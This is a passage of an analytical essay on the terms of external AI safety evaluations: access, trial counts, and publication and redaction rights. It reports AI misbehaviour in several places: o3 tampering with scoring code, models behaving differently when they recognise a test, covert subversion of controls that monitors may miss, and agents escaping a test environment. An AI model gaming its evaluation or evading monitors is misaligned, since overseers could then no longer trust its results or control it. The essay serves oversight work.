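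The levels were also designed for tests of dangerous capabilities. Even AL3 does not include interviews with employees or a review of how the company responds when its monitors raise an alarm. An evaluator that wants to judge the company's conduct has to ask for these separately.

### When more data can replace access

An evaluator that cannot get all the access, data and compute it wants needs to know what it can do without. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this on three audit tasks. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do each task, and varied how much of the target model the probe could see, how many queries it received and the probe's size, which they call "compute".

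The first task was to estimate how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people. The amount of data mattered most. With larger probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because unequal treatment shows up in the model's outputs, and the evaluator mainly needs to see enough of them.

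In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. A probe with access only to the final predictions did no better than a coin toss, however many queries it had. It did better with access to the model's raw scores and internal layers, and after about 100 queries per model, extra data added little. An evaluator that suspects the client of tampering therefore can't solve the problem by sending more queries through the same interface.

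The third task was to detect lies told by four openly available language models. Goyal and colleagues scored each probe on how reliably it ranked lies above honest replies, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they averaged 0.98, and adding more layers improved the score by almost nothing.

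These high scores did not carry over to unfamiliar lies. Probes with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but 0.67 on other kinds, and more access sometimes made them worse. This is probably because they had learned features specific to the training examples. An evaluator with a very good lie detector and AL3 access would still have no basis for certifying that a model doesn't lie.

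Nobody should use these numbers to negotiate how many extra queries would make up for a lack of access to a model's internals, because the classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny and the lies came from a benchmark in which the models were instructed to deceive. The study still gives evaluators a reason to decide what they are measuring before they negotiate access. For a fairness test, a higher query limit may be more useful than access to the model's internals, and the client will probably find it easier to grant.

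### How many trials a failure rate requires

When the client wants a conclusion about how often a model fails, the evaluator can calculate the minimum number of trials needed. Suppose the model fails at a rate of *p* and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An evaluator that sees no failures can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

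With 300 clean trials, the upper bound is 1 per cent. To claim a rate below 0.1 per cent, the evaluator needs about 3,000.

If a contract allows five days of testing and the evaluator can run and check 60 trials a day, the evaluator can complete 300 trials. That is just enough for the client to claim that its safeguards fail less than 1 per cent of the time. To claim less than 0.1 per cent, the client would need 50 working days of testing, or ten weeks. Even the 20 days mentioned in the EU Code would allow only 1,200 trials and a bound of 0.25 per cent.

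The shortfall matters because the five-day test would still find no failures about 22 per cent of the time if the true failure rate were 0.5 per cent, five times what the client wants to claim.

If the client's query limit holds the evaluator to 60 trials a day, the client could raise it to 600 and keep the five-day deadline. If people have to check every result, the evaluator needs more staff or a longer contract. Otherwise, the evaluator can offer to report a failure rate "below 1 per cent", and refuse if the client won't accept that. The client should also consider whether 1 per cent is low enough, since a chatbot that handles a million requests a day could stay below that rate and still fail nearly 10,000 times a day.

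One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 per cent, so the evaluator can no longer say the rate is "below 1 per cent". The two sides should fix the number of trials in advance, because an evaluator that restarts after each failure will eventually get 300 trials without one.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble the use the conclusion describes. Thirty prompts repeated ten times each give fewer than 300 independent trials. If the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, they give only 30, and the bound rises to 10 per cent. If the scoring catches only half of all failures, the true bound is twice the calculated one. A sample of ordinary requests is also weak evidence of how the model will perform against attackers, who will look for one prompt that works and use it repeatedly.

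An evaluator can't rely on a failure-rate bound calculated from test results if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model passes all 300 trials, but recognises 90 per cent of them as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 30 are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, so the upper bound on its ordinary failure rate is about 10 per cent. In practice the evaluator won't know which 30 they were, so it can't calculate a bound. Running 3,000 trials of the same kind would mostly measure behaviour under test more precisely. The evaluator needs different evidence, such as records of real use, and if it can't get any, it should limit its conclusion to behaviour under test.

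### Evaluations that had too little access

Restricted access has shaped well-known evaluations from the start. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked the Alignment Research Center (whose evaluation team later became METR) to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The versions the team tested could not do this effectively.

The team had access to early versions of GPT-4 but not the one OpenAI released, and it could not fine-tune any of them. OpenAI's report on the model acknowledged that the final version had a longer context window and was better at solving problems, both of which could matter for the abilities in question. The report said that a reliable judgement would require testing the final version with fine-tuning. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR later wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4.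 It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would affect the release.

The tests showed only that early versions had failed at these tasks with these methods, and both organisations said so. METR still had to correct people who thought it was an auditor. Accepting the work as a pilot was reasonable when hardly anyone had tried such tests, but the same terms would be a poor basis for a safety claim today.

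Some of this had improved by April 2025, when OpenAI released o3. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors, including METR, had received early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates. But time was still short, and METR did its tests in three weeks with simple harnesses. It said that more effort would probably reveal greater abilities.

METR estimated that o3 had about a 50 per cent chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person roughly an hour and a half. It also caught the model trying to cheat in about 1 or 2 per cent of attempts, for example by tampering with the code that scored it. The short test was good evidence that o3 sometimes cheated, because METR had the examples, but weaker evidence of the limits of o3's abilities. METR warned that its setup would not have caught some other kinds of harmful behaviour, and that testing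 capabilities before release was not enough alone to manage the risks.

Deployers restrict evaluators too. In 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot that paired companies using generative AI with specialist testing firms. One tester was not told how the deployer's guardrails worked. Such a tester can report which harmful requests got through. But when a request fails, the tester can't tell whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it, so it doesn't know whether a slight rewording would get past the filter or whether the result would hold if the deployer switched models.

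One reasonable argument for testing guardrails without knowing how they work is that most attackers don't know either. But attackers can keep trying for months, and a tester's contract is much shorter. The tester could start with a blind test, then ask for the design and spend the remaining days attacking its weak points. If the deployer refuses to share the design, the tester should report the attacks it tried and make no claim about how well the guardrails would resist others.

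The most restricted recent case followed the Hugging Face attack in the summer of 2026. According to Goyal and colleagues, three METR researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed beforehand, and could not query the main model involved. Investigators can learn a good deal about what the agents did from six days with the records. But without the model, they could not rerun the situation with small changes to find out what had caused the behaviour, so they had to base any explanation on the records alone.

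### OpenAI's agreements and its September pledge

In September 2026, Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access", which seemed to mean an end to such restrictions. The agreements OpenAI announced in November go well beyond interface testing, but each covers a defined subject. Passages from the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's post and the assessors' own statements describe what each agreement covers.

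| Assessor | Subject | Main access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's controls, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models and training versions, training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, some researchers | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | How models change internally during training | The models' internal signals | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
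| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts, monitoring records | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks |

This is much better than what evaluators had in 2023. Goodfire will examine the inside of OpenAI's models, which Charnock and colleagues placed at their higher levels of access. METR can look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR assess its monitoring systems again.

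However, an evaluator's access does not always match the question. One claim Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo can start with the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged, but this won't include any attempts the monitors missed. To support the claim, Apollo would also need to search a sample of unflagged activity and know which uses the monitors don't cover. If it can't do both, it could still conclude that it found no subversion in the material it examined.

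Transluce will see only a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can judge those tests, but to judge OpenAI's testing as a whole, it would have to know how they were chosen and what was left out. Transluce can also bring some of its own tools and tests, and it expects to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027.

Critics object most strongly to the limits on talking to staff. NPR reports that under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This may well lead an employee with a serious concern to keep quiet. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that outsiders need to interview employees because they "tell you what you're missing". She made a similar complaint about the lack of access to internal messages, which show what employees tell each other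 when no assessor is present.

OpenAI argues that access should depend on what each assessment needs. Its frontier assurances lead, Lama Ahmad, wrote that the assessors would get deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for "key, relevant and timely safety claims". The company began moving in this direction soon after Altman's pledge. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 22 September the company had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors.

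There are good reasons to define an evaluation's scope. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator working for several developers could accidentally carry one company's secrets to another, and that supervising outsiders takes up employees' time. Six people could not examine all of OpenAI in four months. Starting with a claim and asking for the evidence needed to support it is also a sound method.

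A scope drawn up in advance works only for problems that somebody has already thought of. If the greatest danger lies in a system that nobody listed, assessors may complete every task in their contracts and never find it. Apollo Research wrote in September that meaningful external testing requires "employee-equivalent access". Seven weeks later it accepted what it calls "scoped rules of access", along with the right to explain publicly how those rules limited its work. That was a defensible compromise for a pilot, but it falls short of Apollo's own standard for external testing.

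*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the research institute GovAI, had already proposed a more ambitious approach. It recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments would cover how the company monitors its internal agents, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether the models are aligned. OpenAI's agreements deal with alignment and, to a lesser extent, monitoring. None of the four assessors focuses mainly on security controls and permissions, which is a notable gap given that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had escaped a test environment.

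OpenAI's agreements therefore don't fulfil Altman's pledge, although they may be good enough for the particular claims they cover. An evaluator offered a similar contract should accept if it can confine its conclusions to the claims it covers, and refuse if the client wants a verdict on the company's safety as a whole. Under METR's terms, OpenAI chose the training run, but METR decides what to look for within the agreed limits and can change its approach as it learns more. Other evaluators could negotiate for the same freedom, and for some unassigned days to follow up unexpected findings.

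## Who controls what is published

An evaluator can have all the access it needs and still be unable to disclose what it found. The contract determines whether a report is published, who approves the final text and how much of the evidence it includes. If no report appears, what outsiders can conclude depends on whether the contract allowed the client to block publication.

### Six clauses, from secrecy to free publication

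The table runs from the most restrictive clause to the least.

| Clause | What the client controls | What a published report tells readers | What silence tells readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total secrecy | Whether anyone learns of the work | Nothing, because there is no report | Nothing, because it looks the same as no evaluation |
| Publication veto | Whether the report appears | What the evaluator found, in a case where the client was willing to release it | A warning, if they know about the work and the veto |
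| Approval of the text | The wording | What both sides could accept; mild phrasing may be the client's | Either a bad result or a dispute over wording |
| Open-ended redaction | Every detail that is not already public | The evaluator's conclusion, with an uncertain share of its evidence | The evaluator has not finished or has chosen not to publish |
| Redaction limited by category and deadline | Listed secrets, for a fixed period | The conclusion and most of the evidence | After the deadline, the evaluator is late or the client has broken the contract |
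| Free publication | Nothing | Whatever the evaluator thought worth reporting | The evaluator chose not to publish or has not finished |

Total secrecy is acceptable when the client's engineers want help fixing a weakness and the client will never mention the work outside the company. It becomes dangerous if it binds only the evaluator, because the client can then tell customers that outside experts tested its model, while the evaluator cannot disclose what the tests found. A secrecy clause should therefore lapse as soon as the client refers to the evaluation in public.

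A client with a publication veto can stop a report but not rewrite it, so any published report is in the evaluator's own words. An approval clause ranks as less restrictive because a client that approves the text has usually accepted that some report will appear. But it is worse in one respect, because the two sides can bargain over every sentence. An evaluator that needs approval by Friday might agree to change "failed" to "showed room for improvement", and readers would not know. If the contract sets no deadline and does not limit the grounds for objecting, the client can also withhold approval indefinitely, which amounts to a veto.

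Under an open-ended redaction right, the report must be published, but the client can remove anything that isn't already public. That includes nearly everything an evaluator learns while working inside the company, so readers may see the verdict but very few of the reasons for it.

The contract for Northeastern University's audit of pymetrics was close to the fifth clause, since it specified which material was confidential and set a waiting period before publication.

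Real agreements often mix these clauses. METR did not need the four participating companies' approval to publish its Frontier Risk Report in early 2026. It sent them a draft a week beforehand and made minor edits in response. But the companies could redact any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. Each company could also withdraw silently before approving any of its information for the report. This effectively gave each company a veto over its own part, and readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew.

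An evaluator that is free to publish can still feel pressure to be polite. METR wrote that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It said its work depends on good relations with them. Dropping a claim that is hard to defend is ordinary editing, but avoiding comparisons is a greater loss to readers, since a government or a large customer may well want to know which company monitors its models worst.

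### METR's two reports on Anthropic

METR published two reports on Anthropic in autumn 2026 under different terms. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the first, a review released on 20 October, but did not. For the second, an assessment released on 5 November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

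Readers of the October review can assume that METR meant what it wrote and that Anthropic could tolerate it, but they can't tell whether a harsher review would have appeared. Anthropic might have released anything METR wrote, but one unused veto is weak evidence of that. It would take several damaging reports published under the same clause to show that the company never meant to use it. A veto can also influence a report even if the client does nothing, because the evaluator may soften a passage for fear of losing the whole text.

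The November assessment has much larger gaps, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence behind METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and described other important cuts where they occurred in the text. It warned that it could not describe some of them clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

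The missing evidence matters more because it was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. The conclusion therefore rests on METR's judgement of how to weigh conflicting evidence, which readers can't fully check because they can't see most of that evidence.

Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because outsiders who see only a verdict can't distinguish a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Published evidence also lets other companies copy safety methods that work, and lets scientists with no stake in the industry debate standards. Cotra accepts that intellectual property will require some redactions, and the Hugging Face report left out METR's prompts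 and code. But she thought a careful reader of that report could interpret the events about as well as she could, which was not true of the November assessment.

Even so, METR published a good deal, including its finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report on the same day, under the same redaction and disclosure rights. METR states that this review describes every redaction important to its conclusions.

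That review corrected an impression Anthropic had given the public. In August the company had acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

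By that measure the public sentence was true, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. If the company could have vetoed publication, an evaluator might have been unable to point this out. The November terms are better for readers than the October ones because the report had to be published and METR could show where the gaps were, even though Anthropic cut far more under the November terms.

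### OpenAI's contract terms in 2025

Evaluators had much less protection a year earlier. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* printed excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. An evaluator could use its own work in research publications only if the use was non-commercial, the evaluator disclosed none of OpenAI's confidential information without written permission, and OpenAI had approved the text in writing beforehand.

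The contract defined confidential information very broadly, to include unreleased models and everything they produced, the evaluator's own work product, and the contract's terms. An evaluator that lost a dispute over its report might therefore not have been allowed to disclose that OpenAI had the right to approve the report.

OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Those purposes are reasonable, but the clause it published does not limit the review to them or set a deadline. In the ranking above, the clause is an approval right, which a less cooperative company could use as a veto. Another, more generous excerpt lifted confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets, and exempted research results from models that OpenAI had already made generally available. The exemption helps someone studying a public chatbot, but not someone testing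 a model before release, when a warning would be most useful.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the terms, and it seems to have been less restrictive in practice than its contracts allow. It let METR, Apollo Research and the testing company Irregular publish reports after review. Asked about METR's GPT-5 evaluation, METR's Lucas Sato listed three kinds of redaction: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato said none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a report not meant as robust formal oversight.

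Sato's answer is useful because readers learn from it what kind of material is missing. It is also a modest defence of the approval clause, but the same reasoning wouldn't justify the clause in an evaluation that a company cites as proof of outside oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic both began to present embedded evaluators as such proof in September 2026.

### The negotiations of October 2026

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies privately sought significant control over publication (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026). They said the companies feared that embedded staff might take proprietary information to rivals.

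The companies' position apparently changed during the talks. In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) summarises the sources' account that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on from that position. The sources were anonymous and the talks were private, so outsiders can't check the dates, but the companies' replies confirm part of the story.

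OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. Under this arrangement OpenAI could still redact without a set limit, but evaluators could flag important redactions, which is a clear improvement on the written approval in the 2025 contracts.

Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, findings and what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and sign off reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models work. METR's experience does not fit well with the claim about earlier evaluators. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, yet its review of 20 October, a week after the Reuters story, was still subject to a veto, perhaps because of an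 older contract. In November, METR chose its conclusions, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence readers would see.

Anthropic has a fair reason to worry about new firms, because an inexperienced evaluator could mistake a fault in its own test software for dangerous behaviour, and a correction would get far less attention than the original claim. But new firms are also the evaluators whose independence readers most need to be sure of, because they have the least bargaining power and no record of publishing bad news. A right to comment would solve the accuracy problem. Anthropic could have ten working days to point out errors, the evaluator would decide what to change, and Anthropic could publish a reply if they still disagreed. If Anthropic insists on an approval right, each affected report should disclose it, and the contract should set an end date for it.

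### What Apollo agreed with OpenAI

Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, announced in November, has the most detailed terms either company's evaluators have described. Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training gave models an incentive to subvert controls and the other on its remaining three questions. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, each report will describe Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including any question it could not assess.

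OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even when that information supports one of Apollo's conclusions. It may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and how far they prevent readers from judging those conclusions.

The ban on removing unfavourable findings protects the conclusion but does less to protect the evidence for it. For example, if Apollo found that OpenAI's monitors missed a fifth of the subversion attempts in a test, OpenAI might find the figure embarrassing. But because the figure comes from confidential records of how the monitors work, OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove it on grounds of confidentiality. Apollo could still write that the monitors missed a substantial share, but outside readers couldn't tell whether that meant a fifth or a half, which should make a large difference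 to how worried they are.

Apollo also agreed not to publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests that it is accurate or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in August, Apollo could look for the gap in the system's logs and publish what it found. Without access to those logs, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could not repeat the engineer's remark in its report, but it could tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm a point about monitoring coverage in August, as long as that description did not reveal confidential information.

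This procedure has advantages. Employees misremember things, and one engineer may not know that a second system was running that week. A formal attestation also carries the company's name, so it would be harder to disown later. But the procedure lets the employer decide whether its own employee's testimony can appear, and an engineer who knows this may not speak up. The rule is especially restrictive when combined with the limits on which employees Apollo can talk to. A better version would set a deadline for OpenAI's answer and let Apollo report silence as a refusal.

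Apollo's terms give the evaluator considerably more control than those in the 2025 excerpts. OpenAI now requests redactions instead of approving the text, and Apollo can describe the restrictions publicly. These terms rank between open-ended redaction and redaction limited by category. The agreement explicitly protects unfavourable findings, but much of the information inside an AI company could still count as "confidential".

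### The companies' case for control

A careless report could expose an AI company's secrets. Some of the most valuable methods are simple enough for a rival to copy from a one-paragraph description. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A company may spend a year and a great deal of money finding one such improvement, and it can't make the method secret again if an evaluator reveals it, even in a passing mention.

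In METR's November assessment, the commercial argument for redaction was also a safety argument. METR was studying how AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic, so a very good explanation of the speed-up could have served as instructions for reproducing it. Anyone alarmed by the acceleration should not want every other developer to have those instructions. This is the best reason given so far for heavy redaction, and it would still be a good one if Anthropic faced no commercial competition.

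Published findings can also be misused. A report on which requests a safety filter misses helps the engineers who maintain the filter, but also anyone trying to get past it. Anthropic cites both misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work, and gives computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. It says it gives evaluators deep access instead, so that they can share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

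The fear of leaks is also realistic. Only a handful of organisations can evaluate frontier models, so the same ones work for competing companies. METR had staff inside Anthropic in October and an agreement with OpenAI in November. Even an honest evaluator could pass something on, because someone who has seen how one company solved a problem can hardly forget it when a second company asks for advice. The two security incidents that METR (2026) reported suggest that outsiders may also try to steal what evaluators know.

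These are strong arguments for keeping some details out of public reports, but much weaker ones for a publication veto, because a veto blocks conclusions as well as details. A rival can't learn how to train a better model from reading that a company's monitoring is inadequate.

The fear of leaks is the weakest reason for controlling what evaluators publish, since people can take secrets to a rival whether or not a report appears. Restrictions on people and computers address that risk more directly. METR describes its restrictions in *How we protect confidential information* (2026), which sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know that an unreleased model exists or which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename.

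Reuters' sources mentioned two further measures under discussion. One would have company employees observe embedded teams as they work. These observers could discourage other employees from speaking frankly and could learn which tests the team was planning. The other would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This is reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would leave some companies with no experienced evaluator and prevent anyone from noticing that one company's practices had fallen behind the rest.

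Companies may also have less respectable reasons for secrecy. Bucknall and colleagues note that a company might want to hide which version of a model it submitted, so that it can submit a safer version for testing and sell a more useful one. It might also keep its training data private to defend against copyright claims. A contract that lets the client redact anything "confidential" protects these secrets as well as legitimate ones.

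### Ways to protect secrets without a veto

Bucknall and colleagues describe a privacy problem that arises whenever an evaluator requires information that a model's owner wants to keep private from them. Publication creates a similar problem with readers, even if the evaluator has seen everything. For example, the amount of computing power behind a new model is commercially sensitive, but readers need it to judge whether the model improved because of better research or a bigger budget. One person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that this conflict leads to arguments and redactions.

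A contract can limit redactions by listing what the client may remove, such as model weights, unpublished training methods, exact computing figures, personal data and details of safeguards that would help an attacker. The evaluator could publish everything else, including its conclusions and a description of what it could not see. The contract can also require the two sides to try replacing sensitive details with less specific ones before deleting anything. For example, the evaluator could give a range instead of an exact figure, or write "a change to how the model learns from its own answers" instead of giving the full training method.

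This works well when the secret is incidental to the finding, but much less well when it is the finding's main support, as in METR's November assessment. In a report about acceleration, "information that could accelerate other developers" may cover most of what matters, even though the category sounds narrow.

The client should have a fixed period to request redactions, after which the evaluator can publish. Pymetrics had 30 days before Northeastern could publish, while METR gave companies a week's notice of its Frontier Risk Report. A week is short if lawyers have to check a long document for trade secrets. Ten to 20 working days would usually be enough, but there should be a faster procedure for dangers that users need to know about immediately.

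Redactions could also expire. OpenAI's 2025 excerpts already included a two-year limit for information other than trade secrets, but trade secrets lose value too. If the eight-month estimate is right, the computing power needed for a given performance halves three times in two years, falling to about an eighth. Many of the methods behind a two-year-old model will be obsolete or widely known. The client could keep a redaction past the expiry date if it explained why the detail was still sensitive.

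When the evaluator and client can't agree on a redaction, a neutral arbiter could decide. The arbiter would need technical knowledge, security as good as the evaluator's and no stake in a competitor of the client. The client would explain how a rival or attacker could use the disputed passage, and the evaluator would explain what readers would lose without it. The arbiter might have five working days to allow the passage, remove it or choose a less revealing version. The report would then state how many redactions the evaluator disputed and how many of those the arbiter upheld.

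Anthropic has already shared both the full and redacted versions of its draft with an outside evaluator, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An evaluator with both versions can judge whether the redactions make the public one misleading. But METR can't be the neutral party in a dispute about its own report, so that party would have to be someone else, such as a retired judge with technical advisers or a government institute.

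On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask for an unredacted copy of METR's November report. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to provide the full report or the omitted information. She said the redacted material was highly commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

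Byrne (2026) answered the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but argued that the committee could still receive it in confidence, and asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December. Byrne's argument is the stronger one. Legislators do not build AI models, so the danger to Anthropic is a leak, and the company could reduce that risk by letting members read the document in a secure room without taking copies. The legislators would probably need expert help to interpret it, which is another argument for a standing arbiter. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators already receive the full audit report when a platform redacts the public version.

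**Technical methods.** Bucknall and colleagues also explore cryptographic and hardware-based approaches. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can prove that a statement about its data is true without revealing the data. Secure hardware can run an evaluator's test on a company's model without either side seeing the other's material. This would also help evaluators, who need to keep their test questions out of the company's training data. Simply giving each model version an arbitrary identification code would let readers check that the tested and released versions are the same, without revealing anything about how the model works.

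For redacted reports, the most practical method may be a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the full text. If the evaluator published the fingerprint with the redacted report, a regulator who later received the full version could confirm that nobody had altered it. These methods can establish that a document is authentic or a calculation is correct, but not how METR weighed ambiguous evidence. A proof that a number is below a limit is also of little use if the dispute is about whether it was the right number to measure.

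### Which clauses justify refusal

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September lists editorial control among its minimum conditions. By that standard, an evaluator should refuse an embedded engagement in which the client has a veto or approves the text. In practice, evaluators have been more flexible. METR published its GPT-5 report after OpenAI had reviewed it, and published its October review of Anthropic while Anthropic had a veto.

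In autumn 2026, METR, Apollo and Transluce all secured the right to tell readers about restrictions that affect their conclusions, which is a sensible minimum. An evaluator should refuse any contract that forbids it to mention redactions important to a finding, because the report would look complete when it isn't. It should also refuse if the client can rewrite conclusions, or can advertise the evaluation while keeping the evaluator silent. An open-ended right to redact is acceptable if the evaluator can mark the cuts and explain their effect, although it is better for the contract to list the categories of information the client may redact.

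A publication veto is harder to judge. If the client wants to use the evaluation as public evidence of safety, the evaluator should refuse, because favourable results prove little when the client could have suppressed unfavourable ones. If the work is exploratory, or would teach the evaluator something it couldn't learn elsewhere, a veto may be tolerable as long as the evaluator can disclose it.

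An example shows how much that disclosure matters. Suppose 100 companies sell similar AI products, 30 of which have a serious flaw. Twenty of the companies commission evaluations and keep the right to veto publication, and six of those 20 have flawed products. The evaluators get every result right. The clients then block five of the six reports that found the flaw and, for unrelated reasons, one of the 14 that didn't.

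Of the 14 reports that appear, 13 are favourable. A reader who does not know about the veto would conclude that about 93 per cent of such products are sound, when the real figure is 70 per cent. If the reader knows which 20 companies commissioned an evaluation and that each had a veto, the six missing reports are also informative. Five of those six products are flawed, so a company with no published report has about an 83 per cent chance of having a product with a serious problem.

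If the contracts keep the evaluations secret, the reader loses that warning and cannot tell the six companies from the 80 that commissioned nothing, 24 of which have flawed products. A company with no published evaluation then has a 29 in 86 chance of selling a flawed product, or about 34 per cent, barely above the 30 per cent the reader would have assumed.

An evaluator most needs the right to disclose its contract terms when the client can veto publication. The evaluator can mark redactions in a published report, but if the client blocks the report, there is nowhere to mention the terms. The evaluator then needs a separate right to say that the evaluation took place and that the client could stop publication. OpenAI's 2025 definition of confidential information covered the contract's own terms, so it would have barred evaluators from disclosing this without OpenAI's permission.

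The best time to make that disclosure is when the contract is signed, before anyone knows the result. A client that has just blocked a report will resist an announcement, because readers will guess why it was made. A notice at the start doesn't imply a bad result, and it gives a client with a mediocre result some reason to release it, since outsiders will otherwise suspect something worse. The notice can be as short as "We are evaluating this company's model until March, and the company can prevent us from publishing our report." The exit terms should state what the evaluator may add if it later withdraws. The evaluator should turn down a client that won't accept even this short notice, because that client is asking for a secret veto.

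## What to do when conditions change during the work

Even with good publication terms, an evaluator can't be sure what it will be able to conclude, because partway through the work the client may replace the model, bring the release forward or stop answering questions. Many such changes have innocent reasons, but an evaluator that accepts them one at a time can end up signing a conclusion it would never have agreed to at the start. When management blocks access to evidence, auditors follow steps in a set order under ISA 705. An AI evaluator can follow much the same sequence, though it may have only days to complete it.

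### From the first restriction to a decision

The evaluator should keep a log of restrictions from the first day, so that nobody mistakes it for an accusation. Each entry should include the date, what the contract promised, what the client provided, who made the decision and why, and which tests it affects. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators who refine their own test methods to record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. Evaluators can record the client's changes in the same way.

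Evaluators should also log their own shortcuts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 acknowledges that staff working under time pressure used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it. A misaligned model could use such access to distort its own evaluation, though Anthropic thought the risk was small in this case. An outside evaluator that takes the same shortcut because its deadline was moved up should tell its readers.

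The evaluator then checks whether it still has the evidence for each conclusion it planned to publish. Losing one set of test results may weaken a single sentence, while losing the list of places where a model runs may undermine all the planned conclusions about how the company uses the model.

If a conclusion is at risk, the evaluator should ask for a remedy by a date that still leaves time to use it. Suppose the client withdraws its monitoring records on day 8 of a 20-day engagement. If the evaluator needs four days to analyse the records and three to write the report, it must have the records back by the end of day 13. It could ask the client's project lead to answer by day 10, which leaves three days to appeal to someone more senior.

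The request should include the sentence the evaluator will publish if nothing changes. A manager who ignores a request for records may respond to a sentence such as "We could not establish whether monitoring covered internal use, because the client withdrew its records."

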